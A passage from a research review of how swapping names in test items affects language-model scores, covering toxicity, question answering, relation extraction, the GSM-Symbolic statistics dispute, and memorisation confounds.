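| ScoreDev, sentiment | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

Toxicity runs from 0 to 1 and sentiment from −1 to 1, so the range is 10–12% of the scale for toxicity and 18–21% for sentiment. Which names worsen the score depends on the model. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, but the sentiment model rated the sentence about Rihanna as more negative.

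On Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names of politicians and actors tended to produce higher scores than those of musicians and athletes. The gap of about 0.05 between the extreme names is roughly half the ScoreRange of 0.107, whereas the two would be equal if each name shifted every comment by a fixed amount. The names therefore have both a name effect (a shift common to all texts) and interactions with particular comments. If both ranges are about the same multiple of their standard deviations, the name effect accounts for about a fifth of the variance.

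LabelDist for toxicity was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label. That is probably too high, because the Jaccard distance also counts comments that become toxic. If 100 comments are labelled toxic with the pronoun, 100 with the name, and 75 with both, the distance is 50/125, or 0.40, but only 25 of the original 100 have lost their label. By the same arithmetic, a distance of 0.10 means a loss of about 5%. Some of these changes may also come from replacing a pronoun with a name, whichever name is used.

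### A search for names that hurt everywhere

In error correction, giving each sentence its own worst name lowered the BERT model's score by 14.4 points. Balasubramanian and colleagues wanted to know whether some single names would do similar damage in most sentences. Testing about 5,000 first names in every sentence of a large training set would have taken too long, so they wrote a search that spends more time on names that look harmful.

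For each name, the search keeps an estimate of how much more often the name lowers a sentence's score than raises it. It stores the estimate as a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1 by means of two values, α and β, and has the mean α/(α + β). Both values start at 1, so at first every number is equally likely. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Draw B names, favouring those with high estimates, and B sentences.
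2. Score the model on the sentences as they are.
3. Put one of the names into all of these sentences and score the model again.
4. Subtract the share of sentences that improved from the share that got worse, and update α and β. If 20% got worse and 10% improved, the difference is 10%, so α grows by 0.1B and β by 0.9B.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other names.

With B = 50, this example would change α from 1 to 6 and β from 1 to 46, and the estimate would drop from 50% to 11.5%. (A beta distribution can't represent a negative difference, so the method suits harmful names better than helpful ones.)

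The ten names found to be most harmful lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points. On new data, the drop shrank to 0.1 or 0.2 points. This shrinkage is expected when picking the top ten of 5,000 noisy estimates, because some names rank that high only by chance in the sampled sentences.

Only 328 of the 4,384 test sentences contain a person's name. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't say whether the scores include the other sentences, which would dilute the effect. But even the drop of 1 to 1.5 points is small next to 14.4, so most of the damage in the item-by-item search must come from interactions between names and particular sentences. A name that spoils the correction of one sentence is harmless in most others. Banning a few bad names would therefore help this model little, and a tester can't describe its weakness by listing names.

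The contrast with the toxicity model makes sense because if the training text expresses dislike of a politician, that politician's name can raise the toxicity score of almost any comment, whereas a grammatical correction depends on how the name combines with the words around it. The choice of names also matters, since Prabhakaran and colleagues picked controversial people and the search used ordinary first names.

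### Rare names and names in several pieces

Even if no single name lowers the score everywhere, a property that many names share could still make them harder for a model. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested two such properties and found no clear effect of either.

Balasubramanian and colleagues looked at whether the differences in F1 between company names depend on how often each name occurs in the fine-tuning data for paraphrase detection. Goldman, which occurs in only four sentence pairs, had a better F1 than Microsoft, which occurs in more than 30. Facebook doesn't occur at all and still did better than Microsoft or Google. The researchers suspect that the differences come from pre-training, where all of these companies are presumably common. Their test can't rule out an effect of how often the names occur in the pre-training data.

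The other property was how many pieces BERT splits a name into. They compared error-correction scores for names of one piece, two pieces, and three or more, and found no significant difference between these groups with the original, best or worst names. They did notice that some individual names seemed to cause trouble because of how they split. "Tobey", for example, becomes "To" and "bey", which could confuse the model in the same way as the "In" of "Injuin". This would be an interaction in the sense used above, because a stray "to" does more harm in some positions than in others. It also explains how the way a name splits could affect single sentences even though the number of pieces makes no significant difference on average.

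A later experiment did find an effect of the number of pieces. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) used multiple-choice questions about social situations in which the people are interchangeable. An and Rudinger inserted 686 first names and recorded how often a fine-tuned BERT model chose wrong answers containing particular words. With the name Nichelle, for instance, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". They calculated several hundred such rates for each name, then tested whether a simple rule could use them to tell which of two groups a name belonged to. If the model treated the groups alike, the rule would be right about 50% of the time, but for most pairs of groups it was right nearly 100% of the time. This held when the groups had the same race and gender but different numbers of pieces, and when they had the same number of pieces but differed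 in race or gender. The effects were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

These results don't contradict the earlier null result. An and Rudinger measured which mistakes a name leads to, and two groups of names can lead to different mistakes but the same number of them. Names in one piece also tend to be more common, and the experiment didn't hold frequency fixed, so rarity could explain part of the apparent effect of splitting. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) supports this possibility. It found that success in recovering a name from a model's internal representation of it depended mainly on how often the name occurs in a large training corpus, and less on its number of pieces.

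Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, tried to separate the two in current models. They examined 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces. Of nearly 500,000 first names in Florida's voter register, only 4,052 are a single piece in all 12. They formed 200 pairs, each with a one-piece name and a name of two or three pieces, matched on frequency in the register, length, and association with race and gender. They then measured how strongly the model, partway through its computation, favoured adjectives such as "excellent" over ones such as "lacking" for a person with each name.

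On average over three models, one-piece names shifted 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points of probability towards the adjectives that fit the task, such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant or "worried" for a patient. The difference varied between models, and at the output it shrank for fellowships and reversed for hiring and medical concern. The experiment shows that names matched on social associations can still differ as inputs, but it does not show that splitting a name makes the final answer worse. Nayeem and Rafiei also could not match the names on how often each occurs in the models' training data, because they had no way to observe this.

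### First names with a famous owner

Some first names are common in the population, but in the news they usually refer to one person. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested how language models continue a text that ends in a first name. After "Donald" alone, the largest GPT-2 model gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. When the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend, the probability was still 34.1%.

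Shwartz and colleagues tested whether such associations change answers by writing 26 short question templates about two people and swapping the names. In one template, the first person is good with technology and the second avoids it, and the question is who is more likely to use a personal server for email. The answer should depend on the description, not the name, but a model that connects "Hillary" with Hillary Clinton's email server may choose Hillary whichever description she is given.

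Across five models trained on SQuAD, 7.3% to 15.7% of name swaps changed the answer. RoBERTa-large changed its answer in 9.8% of swaps on average, but in 34.6% for pairs that included Hillary. Emily (19.6%) and Christopher (18.2%) were also among the five most affected names, so fame is not the only cause. When trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about two interchangeable people, RoBERTa-large changed its answer in only 2.5% of swaps.

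This seems to conflict with the finding by Balasubramanian and colleagues that changing a person's name made almost no difference on SQuAD questions. The results probably differ because the questions are different. In their test, the model could match the name in the question with the passage. In the swap test, the name is the answer and the model must choose between two people, so an association with one of them can influence the choice more.

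### From familiar names to random strings

Yan and colleagues also renamed the answer, and they compared kinds of names that differ from the original by increasing amounts. They used three kinds:

- **In-distribution names** come from the answers to other questions in the same test set, so the test set as a whole contains no new names.
- **Database names** are real names from outside sources, such as US lists of first names and surnames.
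- **Random strings** have the same length and capitals as the original name but no meaning, such as "Uqlcs".

The results are averages over five renamed copies of each test set and three training runs of each model. The table shows the percentage of answers BERT got exactly right when people, organisations and places were renamed.

| Dataset | Original | In-distribution names | Database names | Random strings |
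|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

BERT lost 4.3 points on SQuAD and 48 on TriviaQA when random strings replaced the names. Software matched answers to passages in TriviaQA and SearchQA, while people marked the answers in the other three datasets. Yan and colleagues think that a model trained on badly matched passages learns to rely on stored information about names.

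The steps between the columns help to separate two causes of the drop in score. Replacing an answer with an in-distribution name prevents the model from using facts it learned about the original person or place, such as that Michelle Obama is married to Barack Obama. The new name still resembles names in the training data, so the drop at this step estimates the value of entity knowledge. Database names and random strings are less familiar but remove no further knowledge about the original, so any further drop measures the effect of unfamiliar names.

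On TriviaQA, BERT lost 14.4 points in the first step and another 33.6 on the way to random strings. On SQuAD, it lost 2.5 and then 1.8. About 94% of the word pieces in the database names never occur in SQuAD's training answers, yet BERT did just as well with these names as with in-distribution ones, which suggests that unfamiliar names need not hurt a model that has learned to find the answer from the passage.

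The separation isn't perfect. An in-distribution name brings its own associations, which may mislead the model, and some renamed questions may be unanswerable. Both problems would make entity knowledge look more important than it is. A random string is unfamiliar, but its form also doesn't suggest a person or a city. When Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise names in SQuAD passages, it correctly labelled 84.4% of the original place names, 43.2% of those from databases and 27.6% of the random strings.

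They also checked whether the model chose the wrong name or marked the wrong beginning or end of the right one. On TriviaQA, answers sharing no word with the gold answer made up 69.0% of BERT's errors on the original questions and 86.8% with random strings as names. As a share of all questions, these errors rose from about 18% to 65%, while boundary errors rose only from 8% to 10%, so the strange spellings did more than make answers harder to copy exactly.

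Changing place names lowered scores the most. With database names on TriviaQA, BERT lost 36.3 points for countries, states and cities, 19.0 for persons and 16.8 for organisations. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model was exposed to less variety in place names, because TriviaQA's training data has about 12,000 different place names but 54,000 names of persons. On SQuAD, changing persons' names lowered the score by only 1.1 points, which fits the earlier finding that such changes have little effect on SQuAD models.

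Two models can lose points for different reasons. RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT that learned to fill in whole missing phrases, each lost 10.8 points on TriviaQA with in-distribution names. With random strings instead, RoBERTa lost another 32.2 points and SpanBERT only another 16.4. They apparently rely on entity knowledge to a similar degree, but SpanBERT handles unfamiliar names much better, which a single score for renamed questions would not have shown.

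### Names that keep or lose their role

In relation extraction, a tester can control the more specific association between a name and a relation. Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, replaced names in TACRED sentences in four ways. A same-role replacement appears elsewhere in the data in the same position of the same relation; for example, one painter replaces another. A same-type replacement is also a person, but comes from a sentence about a different relation. A different-type replacement is not a person. Masking replaces the name with a marker for a hidden word.

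The table shows F1 averaged over six systems, one of them in two versions. The last column is for LUKE, the most robust of the six.

| Replacement | "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" becomes | First name only | Second name only | Both | LUKE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role | Michelangelo painted the Scream | 53.8 | 50.1 | 48.1 | 64.9 |
| Same type | Barack Obama painted the Balloon Girl | 50.5 | 45.6 | 39.2 | 57.3 |
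| Different type | Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall | 40.1 | 22.9 | 16.0 | 31.7 |
| Masked | (hidden) painted the (hidden) | 33.5 | 20.6 | 14.5 | 27.7 |

With the original names, the average was 68.0 and LUKE scored 72.0. These figures seem to cover TACRED's whole test set of 15,509 items, while the scores with replaced names cover only the 6,277 items in which both names have an entry in the database Wikidata. Comparing the rows with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with the original scores.

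The most useful comparison is between same-role and same-type names. Both come from the same data and have the right type, but only same-role names keep their usual connection with the relation. When Nolano and colleagues replaced both names, switching from same-role to same-type names lowered the score by 8.9 points on average and by 7.6 for LUKE. Part of this drop may reflect poor fit rather than the lost connection, because "organisation" is a broad type and a company could replace a university in a sentence about someone's studies.

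Hiding a name can remove information that the task requires, which may partly explain the very low masked scores that Nolano and colleagues regard as proof that the models rely strongly on names. TACRED has separate labels for the city, state and country where someone lives, and no reader can choose among them if the place is hidden. LUKE's results are consistent with this. It scored 43.1 with only the second name hidden, which is usually where such places appear. With only the first name hidden, it scored 66.7, almost as high as when a name of the same type replaced it (67.8).

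When the models were wrong, they most often answered that there was no relation, which is by far the most common label in the training data. Unexpected pairs of names seem to make them fall back on that label.

### Where a name comes from

The US name lists in the reading experiments provide little evidence about how a model treats names from other countries. Yan and colleagues therefore also used Indian, Chinese, French and Arabic personal names, all written in the Latin alphabet. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

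| Origin of names | BERT, SearchQA | BERT, TriviaQA | SpanBERT, SearchQA | SpanBERT, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.6 | 54.6 | 63.0 | 69.1 |
| French | 55.5 | 56.1 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| India | 53.5 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Arabic | 53.3 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 66.2 |
| China | 46.2 | 44.8 | 59.3 | 65.2 |
| Random strings | 25.0 | 28.9 | 44.6 | 57.4 |

BERT did 8 to 10 points worse with Chinese names than with American ones, and SpanBERT did about 4 points worse. The other differences are small, and BERT's scores varied by 2 to 4 points between training runs, so the order of the remaining groups is uncertain. Yan and colleagues didn't test why Chinese names were hardest. Chinese names are rare in English text, and some, such as "He" and "An", look like ordinary English words when written in the Latin alphabet.

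Scores showed no pattern across 1,500 American first names. Each name was put into every answer that contained a first name, which is the shared-name design described earlier. With SpanBERT on TriviaQA, popular names averaged 73.0% and unpopular ones 72.7%. Names used almost only for one gender did no better than ambiguous ones. Differences in popularity within one country's names evidently matter less here than the difference between American and Chinese names.

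A name's national origin also affects how reliably systems find it in a text. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced names in English news with plausible names of another national origin. Leading systems recognised names from some origins more reliably than others in the same context.

Foreign names don't always lower a model's score. In FLUKE, Otmakhova and colleagues also tested name recognition on about 100 sentences, substituting names from under-represented regions as in their coreference test. Across eight models, the F1 for a sentence changed by 25.8 points on average, more than for any of the other 16 kinds of change they tried on this task, but in most cases the new names were easier to recognise. The average ignores the direction of each change, so it would be just as large if the gains and losses cancelled out. To find out whether a model is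 biased against certain names, a tester also has to report the signed difference, as ScoreSens does.

The same kind of change had less effect on other tasks. Results switched between right and wrong for 8.2% of coreference items and 4.0% of school maths problems. In maths, the figure was 7% for Llama 3.1 and 1% for GPT-5, a difference of only six problems. FLUKE also replaced places, currencies and everyday objects, so names alone may account for fewer of these switches.

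*Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It adapts 1,198 school maths problems to six countries, including Pakistan and Somalia, without changing the numbers, and tests 14 models. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 5.9 points, for a small Llama model. But the adaptations can change other details along with the names. In one printed example, Lisa and Peter, who sell chocolate bars, become Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah, who sell a dish called Sai bhaji. To isolate the effect of the names, a tester would also need a version in which Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell chocolate bars.

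## Name changes in tests of large language models

School maths problems suit name substitution because the answer is a number that doesn't depend on the characters' names. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*, using problems from GSM8K, a standard set. They revised the paper in 2025, after other researchers criticised its statistics.

### Fifty versions of 100 problems

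Mirzadeh and colleagues chose 100 GSM8K problems at random and made each into a template. The names (of people, places, foods, currencies and so on) and the numbers became variables, each with a list or range of permitted values. Conditions on these values keep the problems sensible, for example by requiring that a division give a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 datasets, each with one version of all 100 problems. The datasets therefore use random substitution, but they vary the numbers as well as the names.

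The researchers looked for faulty gold answers by reading ten versions of each template and rechecking every problem that fewer than two models had solved.

The prompt contained eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. All but two of the 25 models were set to always output the most probable next word, so differences in their scores between datasets come from the texts, apart from rounding errors. The interface for the other two, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, didn't offer this setting.

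Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored over 12 points higher on its best dataset than on its worst. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the gap was about 15 points. These gaps are ranges of scores on whole datasets, in which most gains and losses cancel, not worst-best spreads. The scores had standard deviations of 2.99 and 3.38 points, and the expected range among 50 random scores is about 4.5 standard deviations, or 13.5 and 15.2 points. The gaps therefore add little information beyond the standard deviations.

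Choosing a version for each problem separately would give much larger gaps. Let p_i now be the share of versions of problem i that the model gets right. For Gemma2-9B, a standard deviation of 2.99 points on 100 problems means that the item variances p_i(1 − p_i) add up to about 2.99² = 8.9. Each problem can contribute at most 0.25, so the results on at least 36 problems must have depended on the version. Picking the worst and the best of the 50 versions of each problem would therefore have given scores at least about 36 points apart for Gemma2-9B and, by the same calculation, 46 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini.

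Phi-3.5-mini's average score was 5.9 points below its original score. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) describes the result as a drop of up to 15% from the original problems, which confuses the range of scores with the average loss.

### Changing only the names

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested the models on versions with only the names changed and versions with only the numbers changed. Scores varied less between datasets when only the names changed, and the original score was close to the centre of those scores. Changing the numbers lowered the average for almost all models, and changing both lowered it further.

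This resembles the BERT results from 2020, when the original scores were also close to the means under random substitution. In the maths test, names also include foods and currencies, but in both cases the choice of names hardly matters on average.

In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma2-9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form. They write that other models followed a similar pattern. Some problems are therefore name-dependent items for these models, even though gains on other problems keep the average steady.

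Mirzadeh and colleagues find it "both striking and concerning" that changing the names affects the scores at all, because they wouldn't expect this of a pupil who understood the problems.

### Whether chance alone predicts the gaps

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in ICLR Blogposts that such variation is not unusual. If a model has the same probability of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. For Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79.1%, this gives a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209/100), or 4.07 points, and an expected range of 18.3 points over 50 datasets, which is larger than the actual gap.

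The same check works for other models. The gaps for Llama3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o are estimates that Ivanova and colleagues read from the published charts.

| Model | Average score | Actual standard deviation | Binomial standard deviation | Binomial range over 50 datasets | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 2.99 | 4.07 | 18.3 | Over 12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 3.38 | 3.83 | 17.2 | About 15 |
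| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 74.6 | 2.94 | 4.35 | 19.6 | About 12 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 1.87 | 2.20 | 9.9 | About 7 |

The binomial figures are too high because some templates are easier than others, but they show that the gaps are no larger than independent errors would produce.

They don't show that names and numbers have no effect. A model that always chooses the most probable next word would score the same on all 50 datasets if its success didn't depend on the names or numbers, so the variation must come from the changes in the text. The two sides disagree about whether a good reasoner's scores would vary in this way.

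Ivanova and colleagues think that scores would vary between versions of a test even if a model reasoned correctly, because anyone who does arithmetic makes occasional slips, and these will happen on some versions and not others. They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini simple additions and found that accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and required more carrying. They don't count such slips as failures of reasoning, because they take reasoning to be turning the story into the right calculation.

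Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner should solve either every renamed version of a problem or none, depending on whether it can solve the original, so its score would have a standard deviation of zero. They admit that people vary too, but believe the variance is extremely small for such simple problems. They also concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly.

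Harder arithmetic is a better explanation for lower scores when the numbers change than when only the names do. Adding 48 and 26 is no harder when the child in the problem has a different name. A new name could still cause an error if two possible next words were almost equally probable. To find out how much of the names-only variation arises this way, a tester could make a different trivial change, such as adding a space, and count how many answers change.

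### The fall below the original score

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that when both names and numbers changed, 21 of the 25 models had an original score above the centre of their 50 new scores. They suggest that some GSM8K problems may have been in the models' training data.

The strength of the evidence for a fall depends on the statistical test. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88 on the original problems and averaged 82.1 on the new datasets. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats 88 as an exact value. The standard error of the average is 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points, so the fall is 12 standard errors, far beyond the usual threshold for significance. But the score of 88 comes from only 100 problems and has a standard error of 3.2 points. A two-sample test, which Ivanova and colleagues prefer, includes this error and makes the fall 1.8 standard errors, just short of the threshold.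 That test somewhat understates the evidence, because the original and new problems share templates, and a template that is hard in one form tends to be hard in the other.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, allowed for the shared templates. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a mixed model to the results of each:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · v + u_t.

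Here p is the probability of a right answer, v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u_t is the easiness of template t, which the mixed model treats as random. A negative b means the new versions of a problem are harder than the original. To see how uncertain b was, the researchers repeated the fit on 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change when tested one at a time. With 20 tests, one significant result is likely by chance alone. After a correction for this, only phi-2, an old Microsoft model, still showed a significant change, with its score falling from 60.0 to 39.7.

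One hundred original problems are too few to detect a modest fall, so a non-significant result doesn't mean that a model was unaffected. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower in the new run, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If these were easier than the new versions for any reason, nearly every model would score lower on the new versions.

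One such reason is the size of the numbers. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed that the one template printed in full allows only totals from 100 to 500, while the original problem has 62 toys. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three calculations in this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 percentage points.

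Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that the numbers didn't grow much overall and that the models can handle them. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B got 98.9% of the calculations in its solutions right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a problem with four calculations, though, that small difference would lower the chance of getting all of them right from 95.7% to 93.4%.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and confirmed that the new versions contain larger ones. When they added a measure of number size to the mixed model, the fall in scores was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. They also asked the models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. With this method, Phi-2 scored 63.0 on the originals and 66.6 on the new versions. The new versions still had different names,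 so the names are unlikely to have caused Phi-2's 20-point loss.

The new run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. For five pairs of models, Mirzadeh and colleagues' table has the same average for the base model and its instruction-tuned version. One of these base models is Gemma-7B, whose fall from 50.0 to 25.6 is the largest in the table. In the new run, Gemma-7B went from 48.0 to 47.7, while its instruction-tuned version went from 31.0 to 22.8. Długosz and colleagues think that updated model files are the main reason for such differences, but it seems more likely that the instruction-tuned model's figure was entered for both models by mistake.

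None of this work separates the effect of changing names from the effect of changing numbers, because Długosz and colleagues re-ran only the datasets in which both change. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) also criticises GSM-Symbolic for altering several aspects of a problem at once. The original names-only runs are still the best evidence about names in these problems, and they show no clear fall in scores.

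### Newer models on altered maths problems

The losses are small for more capable models. In 2024, GPT-4o's average was already within 0.1 points of its original score. Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, each paired with its original. With step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the new versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the new version in five.

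If the changes were equally likely to help and to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur about 1% of the time. But the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, so the model answered each original about ten times. Results from the same template tend to be similar, so the 1% figure overstates the evidence. Names and numbers again changed together, so even if the loss of 1.3 points were real, it would be uncertain how much of it came from the names.

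Other recent benchmarks based on GSM8K don't test name changes alone. *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) keeps the names and replaces one number with an equivalent expression. For example, "3 times a week" becomes "2 + (sec²(74) − tan²(74)) times a week". *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites the story while keeping the calculation and the answer, and all 14 models in its evaluation did worse on the rewritten problems. A new story usually changes more than the names, so this result doesn't isolate their effect. The closest result to a names-only test of a newer model is still from FLUKE, where 1% of GPT-5's answers switched.

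Current models score 95% or higher on school maths problems, which leaves little room for names to affect the results. Harder tasks are more informative, particularly those in which knowing who the people are could help.

### Renaming the characters in a television drama

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* provides such a task, with questions about the Chinese series *Empresses in the Palace*, whose characters often insult one another politely. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child isn't his. The model has to choose what the speaker really means, what a particular listener concludes, or whether the politeness is genuine.

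The researchers renamed the characters using two fixed lists, or maps, which also replace nicknames and titles that contain a name. Two other language models checked the renamed text for consistency without seeing the gold answers. The 508 questions come from 170 scenes. Each tested model answered every question with the options in three different orders, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Original names | Map A | Map B | Average change |
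|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22 | 32.09 | 32.87 | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B with extra training | 63.39 | 64.17 | 63.98 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 56.69 | 59.84 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.07 | 58.27 | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.36 | 52.95 | −3.84 |

The only model that kept its accuracy had been trained on expert explanations of other scenes from the series. Qwen3.8-Max had the best score with the original names and lost the most. It finished below DeepSeek V4 Pro on map B, so the choice of names can change which model comes first. The untrained Qwen3-8B lost only 3.74 points, but that was over a third of its margin above random guessing, which would score about 26%.

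Two maps are enough to show that a loss doesn't come from one unlucky list of names. For Qwen3.8-Max, the two scores are only 0.2 points apart, and both are nearly 10 points below the original. But two maps are far too few to estimate how much scores vary between maps. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the standard deviation of the two scores is 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 32 times that estimate, or about 1 to 71 points. Adding questions wouldn't make up for having so few maps, because each map applies to the whole test, as in the shared-name design.

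The choice of scenes adds uncertainty to any claim about mock politeness in general. If a fifth of a model's answers switched between right and wrong under one map, the change in its score would have a standard error of about 2 points, or more if questions about the same scene tend to switch together. The loss of 9.7 points is much larger than this, but the losses of under 4 points could be partly due to chance.

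The totals also don't show how many answers changed. Qwen3.8-Max answered 295 questions correctly with map A and 296 with map B, but these may be almost the same questions or quite different ones. It answered 345 correctly with the original names, so there must be at least 50 questions out of 508 that it got right with the original names and wrong with map A. If a tester chose the worst and best of the three versions for each question, the gap between the two scores would therefore be at least 9.8 points. Calculating the exact gap requires the results for each question.

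### Another name for the same thing

Renaming a character combines the two causes of loss from the reading experiments, an unfamiliar name and a lack of knowledge about the entity it refers to. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* separates them by using a different name for the same entity.

The researchers took 14,672 facts about people and other entities from the database Wikidata. They found alternative names for these entities in Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader who types "NYT" to *The New York Times*. This gave 15,888 pairs of questions, each pair covering the same fact under two different names. The models had to answer from memory, with no passage to read.

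The model Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ when asked for his occupation, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. The less usual name sometimes worked better. The same model answered that José García Castro played baseball, but gave the right sport, football, when the question used the name Pepillo II.

The 13 models handled small spelling differences well, such as a missing accent or full stop, but were much less consistent with aliases and abbreviations. Initials were especially hard. Accuracy was related to how often the particular name occurs in the training data and to how often the entity occurs there under all its names. The entity's total frequency often remained related to accuracy even after the researchers controlled for the frequency of the particular name. What a model learns about someone under one name is therefore partly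 available when it is given another.

These results show that a name can affect a model's output even when the facts about its bearer stay the same. They don't show that the letters alone cause the effect, because a model has to link the name Jack Back to Guetta before it can use its information about him. The results also come from older or smaller models, of which only GPT-4o-mini was proprietary.

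### Invented names in tables

In *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2027 journal volume, already out in November 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked eight language models to correct errors in tables. They made two renamed copies of each original table, one with fictitious names made of English words and one with names made of meaningless syllables. The rows, the places of the errors and all other values stayed the same. The researchers also made tables of fresh records, which contain real entities but aren't part of the public benchmark.

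In one table of films, some rows have a range of years where there should be a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected 91% of these errors with the real names, 18% with word-based names and 13% with syllable-based names, although the range of years was the same each time.

The model could have done better using the table alone, because always choosing the middle year would have been right for 167 of 190 errors (88%). But the prompt didn't explain this rule, and a person who had never heard of the films might not have guessed it either. The fall in score shows that the model had relied on knowing the films, but it is less clear that it did anything unreasonable once it could no longer recognise them.

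For other errors, renaming removed the answer altogether. A model can supply the number that identifies *American Ultra* in the film database IMDb only if it knows the film. No one can work out the random number assigned to an invented film, so a lower score on these items isn't a failure of the model. The table of hospitals, in which the letter x replaces a character of a damaged value, has a similar problem. Three commercial models lost 0.59 to 0.72 in F1 on the columns with names and locations when syllables replaced the real names. A reader who knows English can repair a damaged English word, but has much less evidence for repairing a made-up one. Yang and colleagues therefore advise checking what evidence is left in the table before interpreting a drop in score.

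Knowing the entity can also hurt a model's performance. When the researchers gave well-known films different directors and gave the models no special instructions, the commercial models changed 68% to 100% of these entries back towards the real director. Explicitly telling the models to follow the evidence in the table cut this to between 0% and 40%.

### Memorised test items

A model may have seen a public test and its answers in training. It could then do well on the original items because it remembers them, and worse on any altered version. Memorization could therefore explain a drop in score after names are changed. The easiest way to distinguish this from explanations based on the names themselves is to test more than one kind of altered item.

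| Cause of the high original score or later fall | Original items | New items about real, well-known entities | Old items with other real names | Old items with invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the test items | High | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Knowledge of the entities | High | High | Lower | Lower |
| Difficulty with unfamiliar names | High | High | High | Lower |

The film results are most consistent with the models knowing about the entities. On the columns that identify a film, its makers and its actors, the commercial models' F1 scores were 0.17 to 0.42 higher for fresh records of real films than for the word-based copies. Memory of the benchmark can't explain this, because the fresh films weren't in it. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could continue rows of the benchmark tables from memory and found no evidence that they could. The comparison is less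 useful for the hospitals, because 33 of the 34 in the fresh table were also in the old one, although with new data.

The questions about *Empresses in the Palace* are also too new for the tested models to have memorised, because those models already existed when the benchmark came out in October 2026. The series, the novel it is based on and the video commentary that supplied the gold answers are all older, so a model may well have read an explanation of a scene without seeing the question. The characters' names would help it recall that explanation, which would explain why scores fell after renaming even if the models had not memorised the questions.

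Memorisation is harder to rule out for GSM8K because its problems have been public since 2021. A model that had memorised a problem might still recognise it with new names and give the remembered answer, which would be correct because the numbers are the same. The original score is close to the centre of the names-only scores, but this doesn't rule out memorisation. New numbers are a better test because they make the remembered answer wrong. But the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic were also larger, which could lower the scores of a model that had never seen the original problems.

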